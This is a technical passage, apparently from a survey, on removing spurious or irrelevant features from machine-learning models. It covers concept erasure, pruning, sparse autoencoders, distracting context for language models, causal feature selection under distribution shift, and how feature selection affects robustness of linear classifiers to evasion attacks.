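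Despite this drawback, the tube remained detectable. When He and colleagues gave an attacker the diagnosis as well as the embedding, its AUC for detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis fell from 0.870 before erasure to 0.771 after.

They therefore tried making the averages equal separately among patients with a collapsed lung and among those without. The linear classifier's AUC rose to 0.865, while the attacker's stayed almost the same, at 0.767. This version allows the score to contain as much information about the tube as the diagnosis does. A hospital that shares embeddings for diagnosis may accept that, but someone who wants the same average score for patients with and without tubes would not.

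He and colleagues proved that if the concept and the label are associated, an embedding can't have both kinds of equality without losing all its linear information about the label. Even making the embedding completely independent of the concept is not enough to hide the concept. If the concept and the diagnosis are independent coin flips and the embedding is their XOR, anyone who has the embedding and knows the diagnosis can work out the concept.

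An earlier method did worse. It adjusts each embedding according to whether the patient has a tube, by subtracting the average difference between patients with and without one. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this subtracts too much and leaves a new difference between the two groups. Small neural networks then detected the tube better than they had from the original embeddings, with an AUC 0.07 to 0.14 higher.

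### Soft pruning with clean data

Often nobody has labels for the unwanted concept, or even knows what it is. Someone may download a trained network, test it on their own images and find nothing wrong, because the misleading feature doesn't occur in those images. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, propose weakening whatever parts of the network the user's images don't activate. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people.)

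In simplified form, let a be the activation of a hidden unit and w a weight leading out of it. The method replaces w with the value v that minimizes

average of (av − aw)² + λv²,

where the average is over the clean data. The first term keeps the unit's contribution close to what it was on those images. The second penalizes any response to the unit, whether or not the images activate it. The solution is

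v = w · A/(A + λ),

where A is the average of a² on the clean data. If λ is 0.1, a unit with an A of 0.9 keeps 90% of its influence, while one with an A of 0.001 keeps only 1%. The method doesn't retrain the network, so it can't teach it new spurious features.

A unit may respond both to the object and to something misleading, in which case the rule keeps it. Linhardt and colleagues therefore developed a version that prunes combinations of units. It finds the directions in which the activations vary most on the clean data (their principal components) and weakens the others.

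They tested both versions on photographs of skin lesions with eight possible diagnoses. Some pictures of ordinary moles show a colored patch next to the mole. According to BIFOLD's *Publication Highlight*, an article from the researchers' institute, medical staff most likely put the patches there. Only 1.5% of the training images of moles had a patch, but the network learned to associate patches with moles. The researchers pruned it using 700 patch-free images per diagnosis, then tested it on images that each had a patch pasted on.

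Pruning combinations of units raised accuracy on images with patches by more than 10 percentage points without reducing it on clean ones. No other method in the comparison raised accuracy as much, and none removed the effect of the patches completely. Further training of the whole network on a small set of clean images improved its accuracy on clean images but made almost no difference on patched ones, so leaving a feature out of a small retraining set doesn't stop a network from relying on it.

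The method did not always help. One network associated gray frames with mountain bikes, and none of the methods improved its accuracy on framed images, perhaps because the frames had little effect to begin with. Deciding how much to prune is also hard. With no misleading examples to test on, the researchers used the strongest pruning that lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 5%. This rule can lead to pruning a useful feature as well as a misleading one if the feature happens to be missing from the clean data. For example, if a small collection of lesion images has no examples of a rare sign of cancer, the method could weaken the units that detect it.

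*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses training data that contain the spurious feature but no labels for it. Suppose most circles are red and most stars are purple. If color has a strong enough effect on the hidden activity, purple circles will be closer to the average star than to the average circle, so the method can identify them without color labels. It then gives the two groups of circles equal weight to estimate where the average circle would be without the color bias, and does the same for stars. Finally, it rescales each hidden feature to bring the cases closer to these averages. On average, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of cases by about 20% compared with ordinary training.

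In their simplified model, this works only if color affects the hidden activity strongly enough relative to shape. If 90% of circles are red and 90% of stars are purple, color's effect must be at least 1.12 times as large as shape's, and a weaker spurious feature would go unnoticed.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

In the hardest case, the unwanted feature predicts the label perfectly in all the available data. LEACE would not help then, because making the averages equal across values of the concept would also make them equal across labels. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case with SHIFT, a method in which a person decides what the model should ignore.

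To give the person something understandable to judge, they used *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a layer's activations x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + …

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and each fᵢ(x) is a number showing how strongly that direction is present. The sum has 64 times as many terms as the layer has activations, but a lasso penalty during training makes nearly all of them zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each remaining term stands for something recognizable, such as words associated with women. These terms are also called features, but they are part of the network's hidden activity, not its inputs.

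The experiment used short biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could use profession or gender equally well. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the hidden activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and then did the following:

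1. They estimated how much the classifier's performance on the training biographies would change if each autoencoder feature were set to zero. This identified 67 important features.
2. For each of these, they looked at the texts that activated it most and at the words it made the language model more or less likely to produce. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
3. They set these 55 features to zero whenever the model read a biography.
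4. They trained the classifier further on the same biased training set, with those features still removed.

The table shows how often the answers matched the person's profession and how often they matched the person's gender on the balanced test set, along with the accuracy for the worst of the four groups, all in percent. An ideal classifier would match gender 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
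|--|--|--|--|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed using the balanced set | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. After SHIFT, it was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, although SHIFT never used a biography of a female professor or a male nurse.

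The experiment was favorable to the method in some ways. There was only one unwanted signal, and the researchers who judged the features had set up the problem themselves, so they knew what the signal was. Someone who didn't know might fail to recognize it. The autoencoders also missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and SHIFT can't remove anything in that part.

### Are autoencoder features the right thing to remove?

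Later evidence on sparse autoencoders is mixed. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method from Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, applies the idea behind SHIFT during fine-tuning. It identifies directions for unwanted concepts in a language model's activations and removes them while the model trains, so that training cannot build on them. In one test, the training data made a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced such answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was being trained on. The researchers found the directions with principal components as well as with autoencoders, so the success doesn't depend on autoencoders alone.

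Other results from 2025 were negative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried to predict concepts from a language model's activations. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did not consistently outperform ordinary ones that used the activations directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind also got disappointing results when they tried to detect harmful requests, and they gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

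These tests concern detecting a concept that has labels. SHIFT is meant for cases where labels can't separate the unwanted concept from the wanted one, and ordinary classifiers don't help in those cases. The negative results still weaken the assumption that autoencoders find the concepts the model uses. If autoencoders don't find them, a person reading their features may overlook the important concepts.

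The case against using single neurons has also weakened. Marks and colleagues turned to autoencoders because they found almost none of their model's neurons interpretable. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in a language model's MLP layers, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, give as sparse a set of features as autoencoders do. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main role, if positive and negative activations are treated separately. A month later, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

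Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues included individual activations in other parts of the model, where no nonlinear function acts on each one. Their comparison also put neurons at a disadvantage by removing the same number of neurons as autoencoder features, 55 of each. That may have been too few neurons, because in a separate test on grammar, fewer than 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

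If single neurons are interpretable, one could do something like SHIFT without training autoencoders. But even if a neuron represents only one concept, hundreds of others may represent it too. Removing any one of them could then leave information about gender in the model, just as removing any one square of an X-ray leaves information about race in the image.

### Distracting sentences in mathematics problems

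The methods described so far remove the same concept in every case, but what is irrelevant in a written problem depends on the question. The size of a fruit doesn't matter when counting fruit, but it does when working out their weight. No fixed list of inputs, neurons or features to remove can handle both questions, so the model has to work out what is irrelevant each time.

Researchers test this by adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem, rather than removing something, and comparing the answers with and without it. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems. A question about one person's bank balance, for example, might also mention another person's rent. Language models of the time became much less accurate. Taking the most common of several answers helped, as did telling the model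 that it could ignore irrelevant information.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, used sentences that seem more relevant to the question. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such sentences reduced accuracy by up to 65%, though by much less for the strongest model.

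A 2025 study, *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, found that models trained to reason step by step could also be distracted. Adding a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The researchers had searched for sentences that would cause errors, so a randomly chosen remark would probably cause fewer.

Newer models have replaced all those tested in these studies, so the old error rates don't show how often a model from late 2026 would subtract the small kiwis. A fair test would need new problems because the original ones have been public for years.

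One remedy is to prune the text. In *System 2 Attention* (2023), Weston and Sukhbaatar had a language model rewrite the question without its irrelevant parts, then answer the rewritten version. This made the models of the time more accurate on problems with distracting sentences. But the rewriting step relies on the same ability to identify relevant text that the model needs to answer the question. If the model misclassifies a relevant sentence as irrelevant and deletes it, the second step cannot recover the missing information.

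## Does dropping inputs protect against a change in the data?

Dropping an input protects a model if that input later stops predicting the label, but it lowers accuracy while the input is still predictive. In theory, a model that uses only the causes of the label has the lowest worst-case error when the inputs can change by any amount. On 16 real prediction tasks, though, models given every input did at least as well in new populations as models restricted to causes. Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on the remaining ones.

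### The case for keeping only causes

In the earlier example of smokers who switch to products without tar, the stain stops being informative, but smoking still damages the heart. Many shifts similarly change the inputs but not the mechanism that produces the label, so a model that uses only the label's direct causes should keep working.

A linear model shows why. Suppose the label is a number Y = βC + noise, where C is its only cause, and the table also contains another input X. A model that predicts bC + wX makes the error

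Y − (bC + wX) = (β − b)C − wX + noise.

If a shift can move C and X to any values, this error can grow without limit unless b = β and w = 0. Those weights give the causal predictor, βC, whose average error stays bounded, so it has the lowest worst-case error. Nastl and Hardt give the general version in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). Across all shifts that intervene on the inputs, no predictor has a lower maximum average loss than the causal one.

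The result requires that the table contain all the direct causes and that the shift not change how they affect the label. It also allows for arbitrarily large shifts, and the predictor that is best for the worst possible shift may have a much higher error than others if the actual shift is mild.

### Finding causes by comparing environments

Usually nobody knows for certain which inputs are causes. *Invariant causal prediction*, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, looks for them in data from several environments, such as different hospitals. A set of inputs V is *invariant* if

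P(Y | V) is the same in every environment.

The method has three steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, test whether its relationship with the label is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return only the inputs that belong to every subset that passed.

If the table contains all the causes and the environments differ only in their inputs, the true set of causes is invariant. A test at the 5% level will wrongly reject that set at most 5% of the time. Whenever the set passes, every input the third step returns is a cause.

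Suppose smoking is the only cause of heart disease, and two hospitals differ in the share of patients who smoke and the share of smokers who have stained fingers. Smoking passes the test by itself. Smoking and the stain also pass together, because the stain adds nothing once smoking is known. The stain alone fails. The empty set also fails, because heart disease is more common at one hospital. Smoking is the only input in both passing subsets, so the method returns smoking. But if the two hospitals had equal shares of smokers, the empty set would also pass, and the method would return nothing.

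This happens with real data too. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) applied the method to two years of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, with four weather inputs and each day as a separate environment. It returned no inputs in all five rounds of testing, so the model always predicted the average. Its mean squared error was 47.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary linear regression on all four inputs. The number of subsets of inputs also doubles with each added input, so Zuo and Wang couldn't run the method on a census table with 590 columns.

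### When a cause is missing

The theorem doesn't apply if one of the causes is missing from the table. In Zuo and Wang's main example, C₁ and C₂ both cause Y, but nobody has recorded C₁:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

C₁, C₂ and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X has no effect on Y, but it is a proxy for C₁.

A model that receives only C₂ predicts C₂. Its error consists of C₁ and the noise in Y, so its mean squared error is 2. With X available, one can calculate X + C₂, which equals C₁ plus noise. The noise has the same variance as C₁, so the best estimate of C₁ is half of this sum. The model therefore predicts

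C₂ + ½(X + C₂) = 1.5C₂ + 0.5X,

and its mean squared error is 1.5.

Now suppose both models stay fixed and the data change. Extra noise of variance d² in X adds d²/4 to the second model's error, because the model multiplies X by one half. Including X becomes harmful once d² exceeds 2, when the noise variance in X has more than tripled. If the average of C₁ rises by m instead, the error rises by m² for the model without X but only by m²/4 for the model with X, because its predictions account for half of the change.

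| Change in the data | Error with C₂ only | Error with C₂ and X |
|--|--|--|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise in X, variance 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Extra noise in X, variance 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average of C₁ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra variation in C₁, variance 4 | 6 | 2.5 |

The model restricted to a true cause does much worse after the last two changes, even though neither affects how C₁ and C₂ produce Y. Invariant causal prediction would do worse still. If the average of C₁ differs between the training environments, the average of Y for a given C₂ differs too, and adding X only partly corrects for this. No subset is then invariant, so the method would discard even C₂.

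X hurts only because the model still gives it the old weight. With labeled data from the new environment, one could refit the model, and its error would be

1 + (1 + d²)/(2 + d²),

which is below 2 however noisy X becomes. For d² = 4, it is 1.83. Dropping X is therefore useful mainly when there are no new labels.

### Choosing inputs for each environment

Unlabeled data can sometimes show whether a proxy still works. Extra noise in X increases its variance and weakens its correlation with C₂, and one can measure both without knowing Y. Zuo and Wang's method uses such signs to choose inputs separately for each environment:

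1. Fit one predictor for each subset of the inputs, using the labeled data from all training environments together.
2. Measure every predictor's error in each training environment, and summarize the inputs there, for example by their standard deviations and correlations.
3. Train a decision tree to choose a subset based on this summary.
4. In a new environment, summarize the unlabeled inputs and use the predictor that the tree chooses.

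In simulations of the example, this method generally kept X where it helped and dropped it where it hurt. It can't learn when to drop X unless the link between X and C₁ breaks in some of the training environments. It also needs a batch of new cases, since variance and correlation can't be computed from a single case.

The table shows a more basic limit. Extra noise in X and extra variation in C₁, both with variance 4, each raise the variance of X from 3 to 7 and leave C₂ and its covariance with X unchanged. The unlabeled inputs have the same distribution in both cases. But dropping X lowers the error from 2.5 to 2 in the first case and raises it from 2.5 to 6 in the second. No method that sees only the inputs can choose correctly in both cases, so deciding whether to drop X requires knowing which kind of change is more likely.

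On the bicycle data, adaptive selection reduced the error from 35.1 to 33.8. A competing method, which adjusts every coefficient to the day's weather summary instead of only choosing which inputs to use, had an error of 30.4. On the census data, where the task was to predict income and each state was an environment, both methods improved on ordinary regression by about half a percent or less.

Adjusting every coefficient is riskier when a new environment is unlike the training ones. In one version of the census test, the competing method's error for Alaska was 24.1, compared with 0.89 for adaptive selection and 0.78 for ordinary regression. The competing method also got worse in simulations with irrelevant inputs. With eight of them, its error was 3.02, compared with 2.15 for adaptive selection.

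### Causal inputs on real tables

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal inputs help in practice. They collected 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task's data came from several domains, and they trained models on some domains and tested them on others. In a diabetes task, for example, the domains were racial groups.

They chose the causal inputs by hand, after consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They used three categories:

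- *Causal* inputs almost certainly affect the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects them.
- *Arguably causal* inputs include all the causal ones, along with others that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them.
- *Anti-causal* inputs are almost certainly effects of the label, and it is hard to argue that they influence it.

The diabetes table has 25 inputs. Four are causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet are among the 17 arguably causal inputs, because they affect the risk of diabetes but people also change their habits after a diagnosis. The six anti-causal inputs include high blood pressure and heart disease.

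For each set of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural networks, and models that use methods designed to be robust to shifts. They tuned these on held-out data from the training domains. They trained 42,000 models for the main results.

Allowing for the margin of error, the models that used every input were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the training domains and in the new ones. The models that used the arguably causal inputs were also more accurate than those that used the smaller causal sets in every task, again allowing for that margin. In seven tasks, the models that used only causal inputs did little more than predict the most common label.

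In seven tasks, models lost significantly less accuracy in a new domain when they used all the inputs than when they used only the causal ones. One might expect the reverse, even if causal models start with lower accuracy. The loss was smaller with causal inputs only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model avoided a larger loss by predicting the most common label.

The results for anti-causal inputs are even harder to reconcile with the advice to keep only causes. In all five tasks that had such inputs, adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new domains. Yet models using only the anti-causal inputs were no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domains.

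Automatic methods for finding causes didn't help either. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks with reported results. The PC algorithm, which infers causes from patterns of independence, found them in four of 14. It classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though this is more plausibly a result. Invariant risk minimization and similar training methods, which look for relationships that hold in every domain, did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs.

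Nastl and Hardt might have misclassified some inputs, so they also removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, had subsets that clearly did better in new domains than the full set. All of those subsets lacked the column for the skill being tested, such as rounding, even though that skill is clearly a cause of whether the student answers correctly.

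These results are strong evidence against keeping only causal inputs in practice, but they don't refute the theorem. The causal sets were often tiny. In two hospital tasks, they contained five of 7,491 inputs, so they almost certainly omitted other causes. The arguably causal sets were much larger, but some causes may never have been recorded. Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem but doubt that its assumptions hold for tables like these.

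Using every input might work well if domains differ only in how common each combination of inputs is. The probability of the label given all the inputs is then the same in every domain, so the best classifier for one is the best for all. Dropping an input can make the probability of the label given the remaining inputs differ between domains. For example, a model that receives age but not smoking will misjudge the risk at each age in a town with more smokers than the town it was trained on.

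### Did the tests break any shortcuts?

Another explanation is that the domains in these tests were too similar. According to Zuo and Wang, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that many benchmarks favor models that use every input because the shifts don't break the spurious links those models use. In the example with X, a benchmark in which the noise in X only doubled would always favor keeping X.

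Some real shifts do break such links. For example, the network-attack detector described earlier relied on shortcuts that failed on traffic from a university campus. Nastl and Hardt themselves mention two medical tasks where other research suggests that causal methods could help. One is predicting deaths in a hospital after it changes its computer system.

Their results are therefore a good guide to moving a model between populations whose data come from similar surveys or records. A change in how people collect the data can suddenly turn a useful proxy into noise, and the results don't reliably predict what happens then. A benchmark for that case would need test data in which the proxy is known to have failed.

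### Removal can hurt even if the input is redundant

X is useful in the earlier example because it carries information that C₂ lacks. Khani and Liang (2020) showed in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature can increase the error even if the feature adds no information.

In their smallest example, two core inputs determine both the label and a spurious feature s:

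y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

The only training case has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many linear models fit this case exactly. Suppose the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do.

Without s, the learner chooses 2z₁, with a sum of squares of 4. With s, it can split the weight and choose z₁ + s, which reduces the sum to 2. Replacing s with its formula gives the prediction

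z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂.

The correct weight for z₂ is 2. The model without s gives it a weight of 0, and the model with s effectively gives it a weight of α. Removing s therefore increases the error when α is between 0 and 4. For example, the model with s is perfect if α is 2, but removing s helps if α is −1.

The training case contains no information about z₂, so it doesn't determine z₂'s weight. Without s, the learner always sets that weight to zero. With s, the weight depends on how s is related to z₂, and this may give the right weight for some inputs and the wrong one for others. Removing s can therefore help one group of people and hurt another, depending on which inputs vary most within each group. Khani and Liang also prove that removing the spurious feature can increase the error even when the data are balanced so that the label and the feature are independent in both the training and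 the test data.

They tested this on three real or partly artificial datasets, using only 500 or 1,000 labeled examples:

- Each image in the first dataset shows two handwritten digits, and the task is to name the left one. The spurious feature is a separate input that gives the value of the right digit, which matches the left one in 90% of the images.
- The second has photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell whether the person is wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature is a yes/no entry for earrings.
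- The third has online comments, which the model has to classify as toxic or not. The spurious features are words for identities, such as "gay".

The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test cases | Share of cases | With spurious feature | Without |
|--|--|--|--|
| Digits, all | 100 | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| Digits match | 90 | 96.6 | 94.8 |
| Digits differ | 10 | 53.4 | 64.1 |
| Faces, all | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
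| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| Comments, all | 100 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

Removing the feature lowered overall accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points but raised it for the groups in which the usual association fails. The better model after a shift therefore depends on how common those groups become. If accuracy within each group stayed the same, removal would raise overall accuracy for the digits once the two differed in more than about 14% of images, compared with 10% in the original data. If the four groups of faces were equally common, removing the earrings entry would raise average accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%.

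This experiment removed only the separate entry. The photographs still showed any earrings the person wore, and the pairs of digits still included the right-hand digit, so the networks could partly recover the same information from the image.

For the digits, the difference between the two models shrank with more training examples. Khani and Liang also recovered most of the lost accuracy on the images by using the model with the spurious feature to label 50,000 further examples, then training a model without the feature on those labels. The new model was 92.7% accurate on digits and 83.2% on faces. In the linear theory, it learns to reconstruct the spurious feature from the other inputs, so it makes the same predictions as the old model and still depends on the same pattern.

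### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

When a model has several spurious features, removing one may shift its weight to the others. Khani and Liang demonstrate this with three core inputs and two spurious features:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂

s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃

The only training case has z₁ = 1 and the other core inputs at zero, so both spurious features equal 1 and the label is 2. The learner divides the weight equally among z₁, s₁ and s₂, giving each 2/3. Removing s₂ raises the weights of z₁ and s₁ to 1 each.

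The model now reacts more strongly to s₁. Its effective weight for z₂ goes from −2 to −3, further from the correct value of 2. Its effective weight for z₃ improves from −2 to 0. Removing s₂ therefore helps when z₃ varies and hurts when z₂ varies.

The photographs of celebrities show a similar but small effect. Khani and Liang trained one network with separate entries for hair color and earrings, and another with only the earrings entry. They then set the earrings entry to whichever value was worse for each case and measured how often each network was still right.

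| Separate entries | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with worst earrings entry (%) |
|--|--|--|
| Hair color and earrings | 83.9 | 68.5 |
| Earrings only | 83.5 | 66.7 |

The gap between the two accuracies grew from 15.4 to 16.8 points when the hair-color entry was absent. Accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick, already the worst group, fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. These results come from only one pair of features in one dataset, and the researchers had chosen small training sets that encourage such shortcuts.

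Khani and Liang compare their result with that of Yin and colleagues (2019), whose work on image classifiers suggests that making a network robust to one kind of noise can make it more vulnerable to others. The attack detector is a more extreme case, because removing its most prominent shortcuts left others that worked almost as well. After removing one shortcut, it is therefore worth testing the model on cases where the other suspected shortcuts fail, as well as cases where the removed one fails.

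### Selection methods designed for shifts

Several recent methods take possible shifts into account when they select the inputs. They differ in what they assume will happen after the selection.

Swaroop and colleagues assume that the groups are known and that each gets its own model, but that all the models must use the same short list of inputs. For example, a health service might need one short questionnaire for several clinics. The method looks for the k inputs that minimize the largest error in any group. It adds noise to every input, adjusts the amounts to keep the predictions accurate in all groups, and keeps the inputs that tolerate the least noise.

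One of their simulations shows why pooling the groups can fail. An input has a coefficient of 8 in a group with 40% of the cases, −8 in another with 35%, and 0 in the rest. The two effects nearly cancel in the pooled data, leaving an average of 0.4, so a lasso is likely to drop the input even though it matters in both of the first two groups.

The method also did well on two real datasets, predicting income for men and women and for residents of three US states. These tests used only 10% and 5% of the available data, and every group was already known when the inputs were selected. So they show that one list of inputs can serve several groups, but not that it would work for a new group.

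Hanada, Akahane and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift*, offer a guarantee for environments that nobody has seen yet. A manufacturer might have to decide which sensors to build into a machine before knowing where customers will use it. The method removes a sensor only if no customer's lasso model would ever use it. The lasso gives feature j a coefficient of zero if

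|Σᵢ wᵢαᵢxᵢⱼ| < λ,

where wᵢ is the weight of training case i in the new environment and αᵢ reflects the model's remaining error on that case. Hanada and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the left side for all weights between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. If even this limit is below λ, the feature is safe to drop.

In tests on 16 datasets, the researchers allowed only extremely small shifts. The largest δ was about 1/n, where n is the number of training cases, so with 1,000 cases each weight could change by at most about 0.1%. The larger the permitted shift, the fewer features the method could guarantee were unnecessary. The researchers measured how many features they could drop, not how accurate the models were. The guarantee also assumes that the probability of the label given all the inputs stays the same, so it doesn't cover shifts that turn a proxy into noise.

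*Causally guided diffusion* looks for inputs that work equally well in several training environments. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, score a set of inputs by

average loss + λ × variance of the loss across environments,

where a lower score is better. There are too many sets to score them all, so the researchers first train a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images from noise, to generate plausible sets of inputs. They then steer it toward sets with low scores and keep the inputs that it selects most often.

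On 12 tables of 351 to 30,000 rows, this method did better than seven others, including the lasso and invariant causal prediction. On the six classification tables, its F1 score was 0.013 to 0.149 higher than the next best. However, the researchers created the environments by splitting the data or transforming some of the inputs. Their main comparison also doesn't include a model with all the inputs, so it doesn't show whether selecting inputs was better than keeping them all.

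Adversarial LassoNet, from Huang and colleagues, needs no separate environments. It trains on small worst-case changes, on the assumption that spurious features are more sensitive to them than stable ones. This need not be true, since a model is also very sensitive to small changes in a cause with a large effect.

Huang and colleagues tested their method on 87 samples from a lung cancer study, each with 1,264 measurements. Their method was 76.4% accurate, compared with 72.1% for ordinary LassoNet, but it used 256 measurements and LassoNet used 119. When both used about 120, the new method was 19 points less accurate. The test set had only about 17 samples, so each one changes the accuracy by almost 6 points. The test set also came from a random split of the same data, so this experiment didn't involve a shift.

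One test of such a change used ColoredMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which color predicts the label in the training data but becomes unreliable in the test data. Adversarial LassoNet raised accuracy after the shift from 47.3% to 51.7%, and its choice of inputs varied less between runs. But it was 85.5% accurate before the shift, so it still lost about 34 percentage points. Dropping pixels can't fully solve this problem, because the pixels that show a digit's shape also show its color.

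## Does dropping inputs protect against an attacker?

Dropping inputs makes some attacks harder and others easier. It helps when the attacker can change every input a little, because each irrelevant input the classifier uses adds to the damage. It can hurt when the attacker can change only a few inputs but change them completely, because redundant inputs would otherwise outweigh the altered ones. Ordinary selection algorithms don't account for which changes an attacker can make, so they may keep inputs that are informative but easy to alter. Someone who tampers with the training data can also influence which inputs the algorithms keep. A model may also depend on inputs that never vary in the available data, and tests limited to that data can't reveal this dependence.

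### How far an attacker has to go

In an evasion attack, the attacker usually looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the size of that change. Suppose the classifier computes a score

g(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ + b

and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The smallest change that brings the score to zero has size

|g(x)| / ‖w‖\*,

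where ‖w‖\* is the *dual norm* of the weights. Its formula depends on how one measures the change:

- L∞ measures the largest change to any single input. Its dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights.
- L2 measures straight-line distance. Its dual norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
- L1 measures the total change to all the inputs. Its dual norm is the largest absolute weight.

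Under an L∞ limit of ε, the attacker's best option is to change every input by ε, each in its harmful direction. This moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Under an L1 limit, the best option is to put the whole change on the input with the largest absolute weight.

Suppose a classifier gives one relevant input a weight of 1 and 100 irrelevant inputs a weight of 0.1 each, and a case scores 1. The weights add up to 11, so an attacker can bring the score to zero by lowering every input by 1/11, or about 0.09. If pruning the irrelevant inputs leaves the score at 1, the attacker has to lower the remaining input by 1.

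Suppose a classifier averages 100 inputs that are all copies of the label, coded as −1 or +1. An attacker has to flip 51 of them to change the answer. After pruning to a single copy, one flip is enough. Both classifiers are equally accurate on normal data, so ordinary selection algorithms don't favor keeping the other 99 copies.

The table shows the smallest successful change in each case.

| Classifier | Largest single change (L∞) | Straight-line distance (L2) | Total change (L1) |
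|--|--|--|--|
| One relevant and 100 irrelevant inputs | 0.09 | 0.71 | 1 |
| The relevant input only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 copies of the label | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| One copy of the label | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pruning the irrelevant inputs makes the classifier 11 times as robust by the L∞ measure but doesn't change the L1 distance, because the relevant input already had the largest weight. Pruning the copies leaves the L∞ distance unchanged and divides the L1 distance by 100. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports a similar difference for linear classifiers, where having more zero weights is related to robustness against small changes to every input, but apparently not to robustness measured by straight-line distance.

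The right measure depends on the attack. Someone altering a photograph can change every pixel slightly without anyone noticing, so L∞ is suitable. A spammer would rather change a few words than edit the whole message, so L1 is suitable.

*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) uses the same pairing of norms to choose a training penalty. Under mild conditions, training a support vector machine to withstand worst-case changes to its training data is equivalent to penalizing the dual norm of the weights. The lasso penalty therefore suits L∞ attacks. Against L1 attacks, the best penalty is on the largest weight, but this spreads the weight evenly over many inputs, which makes it harder to select a few.

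They tested this on spam, using 200 words as features, and on malicious PDF files, using counts of 114 keywords. As the attacker changed more words or keywords, the classifier with the penalty on the largest weight lost performance most slowly. Demontis and colleagues also proposed a compromise,

(1 − ρ) Σⱼ |wⱼ| + ρ maxⱼ |wⱼ|,

where a higher ρ gives more security and fewer zero weights. It was reasonably secure and used far fewer inputs.

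### Evidence that fewer inputs help

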